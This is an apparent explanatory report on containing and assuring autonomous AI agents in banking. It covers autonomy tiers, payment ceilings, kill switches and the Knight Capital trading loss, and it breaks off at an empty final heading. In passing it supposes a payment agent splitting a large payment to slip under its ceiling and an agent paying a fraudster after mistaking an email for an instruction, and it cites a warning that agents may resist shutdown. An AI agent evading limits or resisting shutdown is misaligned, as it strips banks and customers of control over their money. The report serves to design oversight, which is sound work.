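# Containment and assurance of highly autonomous AI agents in financial services

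## What a highly autonomous financial agent is

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan steps towards a goal and carries them out itself through software tools, for example by sending a payment instruction. Most agents in finance today leave the consequential step to a person, but a highly autonomous agent moves money, trades or changes accounts without anyone approving the action at the time. Whether a bank can responsibly run such an agent depends on containment and assurance. Containment means controls outside the model that limit what the agent can reach, spend or change. Assurance means evidence, open to challenge by others, that the agent stays within its stated limits.

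### Agents, chatbots, scoring models and rules

For example, a bank might offer a manufacturer an agent to pay the manufacturer's few hundred suppliers. Invoices arrive by email, and someone has to match each one to an order, check that the goods arrived, and pay it from the company's account by the due date.

Much of this needs no AI. A rule-based program can pay an invoice on its due date if the amount matches the purchase order and the warehouse has logged the delivery, and leave everything else for a clerk. Anyone who reads the rules knows in advance what the program will do. But it can't process an invoice that bundles two orders and deducts a credit note, because nobody wrote a rule for that.

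A scoring model takes in facts about an invoice and outputs a number, such as a 93% probability of fraud. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a market scan for the US research non-profit FinRegLab, explains that such models are generally static, meaning the same inputs produce the same output until the developers refresh the model with newer data. A rule or a clerk, rather than the model, acts on the score.

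A chatbot that runs on a large language model (an AI model that processes and produces text) handles the unusual invoice better. It can explain the credit note and draft a polite query to the supplier. Its answers can vary from one run to the next, because the model samples from a range of probable outputs, and they sometimes contain made-up information. Quick and colleagues note that this is partly why many financial firms first introduced these models as "copilots", which suggest and draft while an employee takes the final step.

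The agent may run on the same language model as the chatbot, but it also has tools: the mailbox, the ledger and the bank's payment interface. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots on this basis, because a tool call, unlike a chat reply, can change something in the world. Told to pay suppliers on time and take any early-payment discount, the agent reads the awkward invoice, looks up both orders, writes to the supplier about the credit note, waits for the reply and sends the money. Nobody laid out those steps beforehand. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the international body that coordinates financial regulators, similarly describes agentic AI as systems that plan, reason and carry out complex goals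 independently.

In practice people use the word more loosely. Quick and colleagues found it applied to advice chatbots and copilots that cannot act. They also count trading bots, which have executed trades on their own within defined boundaries for years, as a simpler kind of automated agent. The newer kind is harder to test than any of these because checking each component separately may not show how the components behave together. In the manufacturer's case, the invoice reader might be accurate and the payment tool might do exactly what the agent tells it, but the system could still pay a fraudster if the agent mistook the fraudster's email for an instruction.

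The Financial Stability Board now advises firms to recognise that AI agents "do not reason like humans" and can interpret their goals in ways nobody foresaw. An agent told to capture early-payment discounts might, for instance, pay for goods that never arrived, whereas a human clerk would probably ask before paying. The Board's guidance at one stage recommended treating AI as "synthetic employees", but the Board dropped the idea from the final version in October 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

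### The T0 to T4 scale

Agents vary in how much they do alone, and several groups have tried to divide this range into levels. The scale and examples used here come from Hsu and colleagues. Hsu is a former acting US Comptroller of the Currency, the regulator of national banks. They built the scale as one part of a proposed reliability certificate for individual agents, borrowing from aviation and from the levels of automation in self-driving cars. Each tier is defined by what the agent does and by who or what takes over when it cannot continue.

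| Tier | What the agent does | Fallback | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads and suggests, with no power to act | None needed, since a person does the task | A research tool drafts a summary of an earnings call; the analyst publishes it |
| T1 | Helps with single actions; a person starts each one | The person, throughout | A relationship manager asks for a draft email about a fee change, edits it and sends it |
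| T2 | Works through a task of several steps; a person approves every material action | The person, throughout | A loan agent pulls credit data and verifies income, but pauses before each write to the bank's systems |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain or at set triggers | A person, after a handoff that the agent requests | A surveillance agent closes low-scoring trade alerts and escalates any that involve a restricted security |
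| T4 | Acts with no approval at the time; software blocks anything outside its limits | The system, which falls into a tested safe state; a person learns of it afterwards | A card-fraud system approves or declines a purchase within milliseconds, under preset rules |

The supplier agent could operate at any of these steps. At T0 it lists the invoices due on Friday. At T1 it fills in one payment form when the treasurer asks. At T2 it prepares the whole Friday run and stops for the treasurer to approve each payment. At T3 it makes the payments by itself and goes back to the treasurer only when something looks wrong, such as a supplier's new bank details. At T4 it pays everything its limits allow, and the treasurer reads about the payments afterwards, on Monday.

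An agent's tier depends on how the bank has set it up and on how people behave around it, so the vendor cannot determine the tier alone. If the treasurer approves two hundred payments in four minutes every Friday and never rejects one, Hsu and colleagues would classify the deployment as T3, regardless of its settings. They propose examining approval times, edits and rejections, and planting harmless errors among the proposed payments to see whether reviewers catch them. Software would intercept the planted payments before any money moved. They say it is still an open question which measures in such a log distinguish careful review from habitual approval.

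At T3 the agent falls back on a person, and the handoff is the weak point. Research on automation since the 1980s has found that people who supervise a competent machine become slower and less attentive, so a treasurer called on after three months without a problem may not be much of a safeguard. A tester at this tier would measure how soon the treasurer responds, how long they take to understand the problem, and what the agent does in the meantime.

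At T4, the fallback is a safe state rather than a person. A safe state is a tested condition that the system enters when it cannot continue. For the supplier agent, that might mean cancelling the queue, sending nothing further and alerting the treasurer. If the agent stops after the bank has accepted a payment but before the ledger records it, it may pay the same invoice twice when it restarts, so the tests have to interrupt it at exactly such moments. Hsu and colleagues argue that a T4 system with a working safe state may be safer than a T3 system with an inattentive human as its fallback. That seems right, so a higher tier is not automatically more dangerous.

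The scale also has a label, U for "unprofiled", for any deployment whose limits or fallback nobody has specified. An agent with unrestricted access to a bank account therefore gets a U rather than a T4. Under the scale, a U is a fault for the bank to fix or, failing that, a high risk for it to accept in writing.

### Reversibility and the level at issue

The tier leaves out what the agent acts on. Reversibility is how fully and how easily someone can undo an action after it takes effect. Hsu and colleagues grade a draft email as fully reversible, a block on a card as partially reversible, and the release of a wire payment as irreversible. "Irreversible" is a little strong for payments, since a bank can ask for a wire back, but the money's return may depend on the recipient's cooperation. Hsu and colleagues point out that, on this measure alone, an unsupervised agent that only reads data is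 a lower risk than a copilot that drafts a wire for one-click approval.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether an action can be reversed depends on the action itself, not on who authorises it. A system's designers can require a person to approve a payment, but that does not make the payment reversible. The treasurer's signature makes a wrong wire less likely but no easier to recover.

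*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) combines these considerations into a risk rating based on the number of steps an agent takes between human checkpoints, the reversibility of its actions, and its "blast radius", meaning everything it can reach when it fails. The number of steps matters because risk accumulates. If each step independently carries a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a harmful action, an agent that takes 200 steps between reviews has about a 2% chance of at least one. An agent that sends irreversible external payments with little review belongs in a different risk tier from one that drafts internal memos, even when both run on the same model. When harm would be both irreversible and larger than the bank is prepared to bear, detecting it afterwards is too late. Under the framework, the bank instead withholds the permission altogether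 or routes the action through a separately authorised path that no agent controls.

The hard case, then, is an agent that has an open-ended task and can take hard-to-undo actions without approval at the time. T4 agents fit that description when their task is broad, and T3 agents fit it during the periods when they pay without asking. Other scales from 2026 put a boundary in much the same place. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security threats to agents in commerce, reserves its highest level for agents that manage a portfolio or financial operation with no human oversight of individual transactions. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) has a level at which people rely on goals and constraints set in advance instead of supervising execution, even where actions may be irreversible. The paper's forecast is that most real uses will stay below that level. The worked example in Hsu and colleagues,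 a bank's agent for sorting out problem payments, is also below it, since the agent runs at T2 and has no permission to move funds.

Card-fraud systems have long made decisions of the T4 kind, but they do not plan, so they are hardly agents on the definition above. A fraud system can only approve or decline each purchase. A wrong decline annoys a customer, who can try again, and a wrong approval loses roughly the price of one purchase. The bank sees enormous numbers of similar cases and later learns which were fraudulent, so it can measure the error rate and adjust the system. The supplier agent, by contrast, chooses whom to pay, how much and when, and corresponds with outsiders. A long record of good card decisions is therefore very weak evidence of how the supplier agent would behave.

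### Why containment and assurance need each other

Suppose the bank gives the supplier agent two action ceilings, or hard limits on what it can do: $50,000 for a single payment and $400,000 for a day. If nobody has tried to get past these ceilings, the bank has containment only on paper. The payment tool might refuse to pay a $120,000 invoice, and the agent, still trying to pay on time, might send three payments of $40,000 instead. Or the ceilings might apply to the ordinary payment screen, while the agent's login also opens an older channel, with no ceiling, for uploading batches of payments. Such gaps are common. Hsu and colleagues describe a policy that allows read-only access while the login actually in use can also write, and they expect the first round of real testing to turn up "controls documented but unconfigured, permissions broader than policy".

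Suppose instead that the bank has run the agent on 10,000 test invoices without a wrong payment, but has set no ceiling. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, zero failures in 10,000 independent trials is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate as high as about 3 in 10,000. For a company that pays 2,000 invoices a month, that rate would mean a wrong payment roughly every seven weeks, and without a ceiling each one could be as large as the account balance. The actual risk could be higher, because this calculation assumes that future invoices resemble the test invoices and that the agent stays the same. Fraudsters will deliberately submit invoices unlike those in the test, and the agent changes when the vendor ships a new model.

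The ceiling is a simple rule, far easier to test thoroughly than the agent, and if it holds, the manufacturer can lose at most $400,000 a day, whatever the agent does. But the ceiling does not make the agent any better at its job. The agent could still lose $400,000 a day through payments of permitted size, so the test record has to show that such days are very unlikely.

The evidence must also support a specific claim. *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026), a letter from MLCommons to the Financial Stability Board, argues against any single, unbounded claim that a system is "safe". A claim should name its operating boundary: the autonomy tier, the domain, the permitted and prohibited actions, and the controls. For the supplier agent, the claim might be that it operates at T4 under the two ceilings, handles only domestic invoices, pays only suppliers on an approved list, and cannot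 add a supplier or change bank details. One payment to an account off the list would refute it. MLCommons, the non-profit consortium that also sponsors the Hsu proposal, thinks uncertainty about how regulators will react is holding many banks back from using agents, and that better assurance would help. It makes benchmarks, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the difficulty it describes is real.

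### Model risk management and the three lines of defence

Banks already use model risk management to document, independently validate and monitor the models they rely on. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US banking agencies, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into estimates. This definition covers the invoice-fraud score but not the simple payment rules. The bank lists each such model in an inventory and records its purpose and assumptions. It normally validates the model before first use, then keeps comparing the model's estimates with actual outcomes. Throughout, the agencies look for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get things changed.

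This fits within a broader division of labour, the three lines of defence, which the Basel Committee's *Operational risk* (2026) sets out for banks worldwide. The first line is the business unit, which identifies and controls its own risks and reports those that remain. The second is an independent risk function, which forms its own view of those risks and challenges the business unit's view. The third is independent assurance, usually internal audit, which reviews whether the other two are doing their work and reports to the board. For the supplier agent, the payments business would set the $400,000 ceiling, the risk function would ask why it is not $100,000 and check whether the ceiling can fail, and the auditors would check that this challenge took place and that the business fixed any weaknesses it exposed.

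These arrangements are hard to apply to an agent. A validator can compare the fraud score with what happened, and the model behind it mostly stays the same between reviews. The supplier agent produces a chain of actions that may differ each time, and a vendor's update can change its behaviour overnight. The US agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving", so a bank that follows it would validate the fraud score but have to work out for itself how to handle the agent that reads the score and sends the payment.

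## Knight Capital's 2012 loss and the limits placed on automated trading

US guidance on models leaves agents out, but regulators have long experience with automated trading systems, which also commit a firm's money without anyone approving each action. These systems send orders to stock exchanges in fractions of a second. On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of them cost its owner, the New Jersey broker Knight Capital, more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The program used no AI, but the case is relevant to agents because a simple limit outside the program would have contained the loss regardless of what the program was doing.

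### The morning of 1 August 2012

Knight accounted for roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The fullest official account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), settled its case against the firm. Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

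The failure began in Knight's order router, SMARS, which received a customer's order (the "parent") and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other venues until the parent was filled. An old feature, Power Peg, used a counter to add up the shares already traded and stop the child orders once the parent was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. If anyone switched it on after that, it would keep sending child orders even after the parent was filled.

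In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors' orders, due to open on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. The same flag now started the new retail code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

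Knight's staff received a warning before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system reacting to orders for pre-market trading sent them 97 automated emails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on the emails. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived.

Over the next 45 minutes, 212 customer orders set off Power Peg. The router sent child orders for each one in rapid succession, regardless of how many shares it had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly.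 Power Peg was still on those servers, so the next flagged orders set it off there as well.

As a result, Knight made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, nearly 19,000 for each customer order, covering more than 397 million shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks that it had not meant to own. In the other 74 stocks it was "short" by about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not have and would need to buy them back. Its trades also moved prices for other investors. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

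The losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The $12 million fine equaled what Knight had lost, on average, every 70 seconds during the trading error.

### What an earlier stop would have saved

Averaged over the 45 minutes, Knight lost about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. Its unwanted positions, long and short added together, grew by about $148 million a minute. If they built up evenly, stopping the router earlier would have had roughly these effects:

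| Router stopped after | Unwanted positions | Loss, in proportion to positions | Loss, square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | $25 million | $1.7 million | $0.1 million |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million | $1.5 million |
| 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million | $17 million |
| 15 minutes | $2.2 billion | $153 million | $89 million |
| 45 minutes (actual) | $6.65 billion | $460 million | $460 million |

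The proportional estimate is probably too high for the early stops, because small positions are cheaper to get out of than large ones. The last column uses a rule of thumb from research on trading costs, that the cost per share rises with the square root of the amount traded. This makes the loss after *t* minutes $460 million × (*t*/45)^1.5. Both estimates are approximate, but under either one, a stop within the first minute would have prevented at least about 98% of the loss.

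A position-size limit can produce such a stop without anyone noticing a problem first. On the same assumptions, a $1 billion cap would have halted the router in just under seven minutes, for a loss of $27 million to $69 million, and a $100 million cap in about 40 seconds, for a loss of $1 million to $7 million.

Knight had a much tighter limit than either. The unwanted shares were piling up in an internal holding account, the 33 Account, which had a position limit of $2 million. At the average rate, they would have passed it in under a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order, so the router kept sending orders.

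Knight relied on people to monitor its risk. Its main risk-monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had happened. It raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them, and in heavy trading its figures were late and inaccurate. Senior staff saw positions in the 33 Account growing when the market opened, but the account mixed positions from several sources, and they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. An automatic block would have worked without anyone knowing the source. Knight already had such a control for certain strategies of one trading group, whose trading its systems shut down when losses passed a limit.

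### The Market Access Rule

The SEC's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) already required such a block. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with all of it by the end of November 2011. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, whether they trade for customers or with their own money.

The rule requires the controls to work before an order reaches the market. The broker sets a credit or capital threshold for each customer and for itself, and its systems must stop orders that would take the total over the threshold. They must also stop orders whose price or size is out of bounds, singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these systems, so it cannot lend its exchange connection to a fast-trading customer and rely on the customer's checks.

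The SEC found that Knight had no firm-wide capital threshold that could block orders. The position limits it set for some trading groups ignored orders already sent but not yet filled. Most of its checks for erroneous orders ran before orders reached the router, and nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. One check capped the price of child orders but not their number, and it did not cover orders that arrived before the open for the opening auction, as the 212 orders had. Knight lacked adequate controls over installing new code and over old code left on its servers, and it had given staff no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its written description of its controls was incomplete. The router's short sales also broke separate rules, because Knight had not marked them as short or arranged to borrow the shares.

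The remaining breaches were failures of assurance. Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance department led a review of the firm's controls and concluded that they complied with the rule. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they functioned. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. This kind of review can miss a route to the market that has no controls, even when every control it lists works.

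In October 2011, a trading desk mistakenly quoted prices from leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. In March 2012, the chief executive signed the annual certificate that the rule requires. It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply, when it should have stated that the controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error the chief executive had not noticed.

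The SEC believed that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the incident. That is probably right, but such a check does nothing about faults that start elsewhere. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC, Agrees to Pay $12 Million*, a note by the law firm WilmerHale, lists a broader safeguard among its lessons for other brokers: controls that halt a system when its behaviour becomes abnormal. Firms had good reason to pay attention, since the settlement was the SEC's first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5 (SEC, 2013).

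### The European rules and exchange circuit breakers

The EU's equivalent is a 2017 regulation, usually called RTS 6, that fills in the details of the MiFID II directive on financial markets. It has applied since January 2018 and is more specific than the American rule. Every firm that trades by algorithm must have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders on any or all trading venues. The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is behind each order, so that it can stop part of its trading rather than all of it.

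RTS 6 also requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. Another required control is a throttle that counts how often a strategy has run and, after a preset number of repetitions, disables the system until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A throttle on the router's output would have been well suited to stopping Power Peg, but one upstream of the router would not have triggered, because it would have counted only 212 ordinary customer orders.

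A firm must test a new or substantially changed algorithm away from the live market, then release it under preset limits, for example on the number of instruments it trades. During trading, alerts must reach staff within five seconds of the event. Once a year, the firm assesses its systems and controls, including through stress tests at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. The risk function writes a validation report, internal audit examines it, and senior management approves it. The firm still chooses most of the numbers itself, so a firm with a $5 billion limit might formally comply with the rule but get little protection from it.

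Exchange circuit breakers halt trading in one stock or across the whole market, but they do not stop an individual firm from trading. In the United States, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close halts all share trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% halts it again, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The first two halts apply only before 3:25 p.m. Individual stocks have price bands around their recent average, and trading in a stock pauses for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. These halts give people time to think and place new orders, but they are poor protection for a firm in Knight's position. Knight's unwanted purchases and sales nearly offset each other, so they would have had little effect on a market-wide index, and the prices of most of its 154 stocks moved too little to trigger a halt at 10%.

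### The Bank of England and a kill switch for AI trading

Limits on each firm also do not rule out herding across firms. If AI agents at fifty firms read the same news in the same way and all start selling, the market might collapse even though every agent stays within its own limits. The Bank of England has been studying this risk, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (April 2026). Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the UK financial system as a whole, raised related worries in May 2024. According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, he warned that trading agents might amplify shocks or collude without being detected, and that firms' heads of trading would answer for the results.

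The Bank's clearest statement on kill switches is *Agents of change*, a June speech by Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability (Breeden, 2026). Breeden described experiments with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank that simulate markets full of AI agents. She said the work could explore whether markets need guardrails, such as a circuit breaker or a kill switch, to curb or halt trading everywhere when faulty AI models set off a "market meltdown", and whether an agent's objectives might include public policy goals. She did not say who would operate a kill switch or what would trigger it. She thought it was unlikely to be realistic to keep a person in the loop for every action an agent takes, and noted that trading firms currently use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research.

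Since then the Bank's language has become more urgent. In September, Popowicz (2026) reported in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, had called for an AI kill switch. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026), the Financial Policy Committee cited recent incidents as further evidence that both single agents and groups of agents are hard to control. The committee wants safeguards to increase as firms give their agents more authority, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

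A kill switch can itself do harm, because cancelling a firm's orders does not close its positions. When Knight stopped sending orders, it still held $6.65 billion of unwanted positions and had to get out of them. If someone cuts off a dealer that has sold options and is continually trading shares to offset the risk, the dealer keeps the options and loses the hedge. Stopping many firms at once also removes some of the buyers that everybody else needs. In November, Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Hall had separately warned that AI trading agents could themselves threaten the supply of liquidity. A market that depends more on agents for its buying and selling loses more when an authority switches them off.

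The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 offers evidence both for and against automatic halts. As US share prices fell, many automated traders paused or withdrew under their own safety rules, and with few buyers left, some shares briefly traded for a penny. Each firm's decision to stop was sensible, but together these decisions made the fall much worse. That afternoon, a Chicago exchange paused trading in the main stock-index future for five seconds, and the price steadied when trading resumed. Individual shares had no such pause and kept falling for some minutes.

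China had less success with a new circuit breaker in January 2016. It halted trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. The market closed twice in four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators then suspended the circuit breaker. A common explanation is that investors rushed to sell before trading halted.

One reply to the objection is to make the switch narrower. A firm can cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest, or let a faulty system send only orders that reduce its positions. Another reply is to briefly pause all traders together, as the Chicago exchange did, so that sellers do not keep trading after the buyers have left. These replies work fairly well for a switch inside one firm and for a short, general pause. They work much less well for a switch that stops only AI traders, because other sellers would carry on without them, much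 as in the 2010 share market. The case for that kind of switch is weak unless the simulations show that the agents do more harm by trading than their absence would.

### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

The main lesson for AI agents is that an action ceiling should sit outside the decision-making code, at the last point before an action takes effect, and should block the action rather than alert someone. It should apply to the total of everything the system has done, including actions sent but not yet complete. Such a ceiling would have worked at Knight even if nobody knew that Power Peg existed. It can also stop an AI agent at the payment interface before anyone understands why the agent has gone wrong, which may be much harder to work out than it was at Knight.

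Some of Knight's smaller failures also have close equivalents in AI agents. The old code left on its servers resembles an old login that an agent no longer needs but can still use. Knight also failed to compare the orders coming in with the orders going out. For the manufacturer's supplier agent, the equivalent check would confirm that the day's payments match approved invoices and that no invoice is paid twice. Finally, Knight's staff removed the wrong code while repairing a live system under pressure. A bank would do better to decide in advance when to cut an agent off, and to investigate once it has done so.

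The comparison is weaker here because the supplier agent can do more kinds of things than Knight's router could. The router could only send orders to buy or sell listed shares, and a simple program can check the few numbers that fully describe each order. The supplier agent can write emails, read attachments and choose among tools, so a limit on one kind of action may leave another open. Power Peg also just repeated the same mistake, whereas the supplier agent might get around its payment ceiling by splitting a large payment.

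A trading firm can value all its positions at any moment, so it can set an automatic limit on losses as well as on position size. The bank cannot limit losses on the manufacturer's payments in the same way, because a payment to a fraudster looks like any other until the real supplier complains, perhaps weeks later. A trading position also keeps most of its value. Knight lost about seven cents for each dollar of unwanted positions, whereas the manufacturer could lose the whole of a wrong payment. The payment ceiling also counts legitimate payments, so the bank cannot set it below what the manufacturer needs to spend on a normal day.

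Stopping an agent may also be harder. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, warns that agents may resist shutdown and that a system spread across cloud services often has no single physical off-switch. A bank that cannot find and stop every copy of its own agent can still refuse the agent's payment instructions, provided that every route to the money runs through a system the bank controls.

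## How far banks have let agents act alone

Decades ago, banks let trading programs like Knight's act alone, but they have been much more cautious with AI agents. In nearly every deployment that large banks have publicly described, the agent reads, drafts or proposes, and an employee or customer decides whether to move money. The exceptions are mostly small pilots, older systems that do not plan, and products from non-bank firms.

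### What the agents do and who approves it

The banks do not use the T0 to T4 scale, so the tiers below are inferred from how they and others describe each system.

| Deployment | What the agent does | Who approves | Implied tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNY, payment repairs | Corrects addresses and country codes on payments | An employee reviews the corrected payment | T2 |
| BNY, client enquiries | Looks up records and drafts a reply | A manager reviews the reply | T2 |
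| DBS, credit memos | Assembles a draft memo on a corporate borrower | A relationship manager questions and finishes it | T0 or T2 |
| DBS Joy | Answers companies' questions about their own payments | Nobody, since it only retrieves information | T0 |
| NatWest, complaints (in testing) | Investigates a complaint and summarises it | A complaint handler | T0 or T2 |
| NatWest, Cora assistant | Answers customers' questions about their spending | Nobody, since it only retrieves information | T0 |
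| Starling Assistant | Sets up savings transfers and bill payments | The customer, by asking for them | T1 or T2 |
| Lloyds assistant (as announced) | Plans and carries out a transaction | The customer, by asking for it | T1 or T2 |

BNY, the New York bank that moves about $2.5 trillion a day for other institutions, has gone further than most. Hsu and colleagues cite BNY's figure of 20,000 employees building agents on Eliza, its internal AI platform. BNY also has "digital employees", each of which can be a bundle of agents with its own login and email address, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025). BNY's *AI In the Next Phase* counted more than 100 of them in autumn 2025. *The making of a Frontier Firm*, a case study by Microsoft, one of BNY's suppliers, reports that the number has since reached nearly 140 and that each has a human supervisor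 who assigns its tasks and reviews its output.

One digital employee repairs cross-border payments with incomplete addresses. It uses a mapping service to work out whether "York" is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia, checks the country code, and sends the corrected payment to a person for review. Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* includes BNY's payment agents among its "real autonomous agents", but an agent that waits for that review is at T2.

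Whether it stays there depends on the reviewers. Microsoft reports that payment checks that used to take five or six minutes now clear in under 30 seconds. If that includes the review, the reviewer has very little time to check the payment, and approval by habit would make this a T3 deployment. The reviewers did send some of the agent's work back, which suggests they were reading it. BNY's team concluded that they were rejecting work that was not wrong because they were attached to the old way of doing things, and it responded with coaching and retraining. That may well have been right, but if reviewers learn to reject less, BNY loses one of the few signs that they are still checking.

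DBS, the largest bank in Southeast Asia, bases its lending to large companies on memos prepared by a chain of 70 to 80 agents. The agents read annual reports, news, industry analysis and the bank's own notes. Computer Weekly's *DBS holds off on letting AI agents run on their own* reports that the memo they produce is not ready for approval, and that the relationship manager questions the system through a chat window and asks it for evidence. After a pilot with 150 staff, DBS extended the system to about 1,500, according to finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers*. The agents are hard to place in a tier because they have no power to lend, which makes them T0, but they carry out a long task, which makes them T2.

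The bank's assistant for corporate customers, Joy, shows how loosely banks use the word "agentic". In July, DBS (2026) announced that Joy had become "fully agentic" for its 350,000 corporate users in Singapore. The announcement's examples are questions such as whether a payment to a certain company went through. Joy used to explain where to find such answers and now looks them up itself, which is useful but still T0. DBS planned to let digibot, its assistant for individuals, do more in the last quarter of 2026, including blocking cards and requesting fee waivers when a logged-in customer asks.

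British banks have moved faster than their European rivals to use agents with customers, but they started from a low level. NatWest is testing an agent that gathers the facts of a complaint and passes a summary to an employee for approval. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers, is supervising the test. Dongha's *Collaborating with the Financial Conduct Authority on testing* describes daily tracking of the agent's accuracy and how often it makes things up. NatWest also planned to give 25,000 customers an "agentic financial assistant", which NatWest Group's *Being a trusted partner for tomorrow's banking through technology* describes as a way to ask about recent spending.

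Starling's assistant can do more. A customer can ask it to work out how much to save each month for a £500 trip to Paris and set up the transfers, and it can also organise bill payments. The launch announcement from Starling (2026) does not mention a separate confirmation step. If there is none, the assistant could put a misunderstood amount straight into a standing instruction. The harm would be small for savings, because the money stays in the customer's own account, but a bill payment goes to someone else.

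Lloyds began testing its own assistant on 7,000 employees in late 2025. Bloomberg's *Lloyds Tasks 7,000 Staffers With Testing Out AI Assistant* (2025) describes it as able to plan and execute a transaction after a chat with the user. Lloyds planned a full customer launch during 2026, according to Financial IT's *Lloyds Banking Group Expects Over £100 Million in Value from Next-Generation AI* (2026). Its chief data officer told Reuters, for *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), that the bank might one day move savings into tax-free accounts automatically if customers agreed beforehand. That would be T3 or T4, but it was only an idea.

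Less is known about the large American banks. JPMorgan, Citi and Wells Fargo run in-house agent platforms similar to BNY's, according to Hsu and colleagues. Reuters reported in December 2025 that JPMorgan was using agents for back-office work and would not comment on any plans for customers. Neither description covers what the agents may do without approval, so assigning these banks a tier would be a guess.

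### Announcements, measurements and surveys

In *An agentic bank?*, an October article for the trade publication Risk.net, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise scepticism about banks' claims of AI adoption, because the terms are not clearly defined and nobody has a good way to measure the return. According to Finadium's *Evident*, the research firm Evident had already gone further, concluding that banks overpromise and underdeliver on agents and that even BNY and Capital One keep people involved "at every turn".

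Banks publish some measurements. BNY's open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%, according to Microsoft, and DBS credits growing use of Joy with part of a 7% fall in calls and emails to customer service. These figures describe results, though they come from parties with an interest in good news. They don't measure autonomy, because neither shows how many actions an agent took without approval or what share of those were wrong. Volume figures are even less informative. Barclays runs 120,000 client emails a day through Anthropic's model Claude, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026), but that number would be the same whether Claude sorted the emails or answered them. Lloyds' half-year results mention an AI agent that helps new investors get started, but they do not attribute any financial effect to it, as Insurance Business' *UK's biggest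 financial groups are racing to deploy AI* (2026) points out.

Survey estimates of how many banks use AI agents vary widely. EMARKETER's *Banks need a plan for agentic AI* reports an American Banker survey in which 18% of banking leaders said their bank was "actively deploying" agentic AI and another 33% said it was running pilots. ProSight's *What agentic AI means for banks* cites a Google Cloud study which found that 53% of financial institutions had agents in production. The two surveys asked different people different questions, and companies that sell AI paid for both (SoundHound AI commissioned the first). Much of the gap could also come from what respondents count as an agent. Global Finance's *AI In Finance* gives BBVA Peru's "Blue Buddy" as an example of true agentic AI, but Blue Buddy finds answers in product manuals and regulations. Banks that count such tools as agents will report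 more deployment than banks that reserve the word for software that moves money.

Even a perfectly consistent survey of this kind would not show how much autonomy banks allow, because it counts institutions. A bank with one T0 agent and a bank with a thousand T4 agents count equally, and all 53% could be using agents that never act alone. A better question would be how many payments, trades or account changes the bank's agents completed last month without approval, their total value, and how many the bank later had to reverse.

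### Agents that already spend money alone

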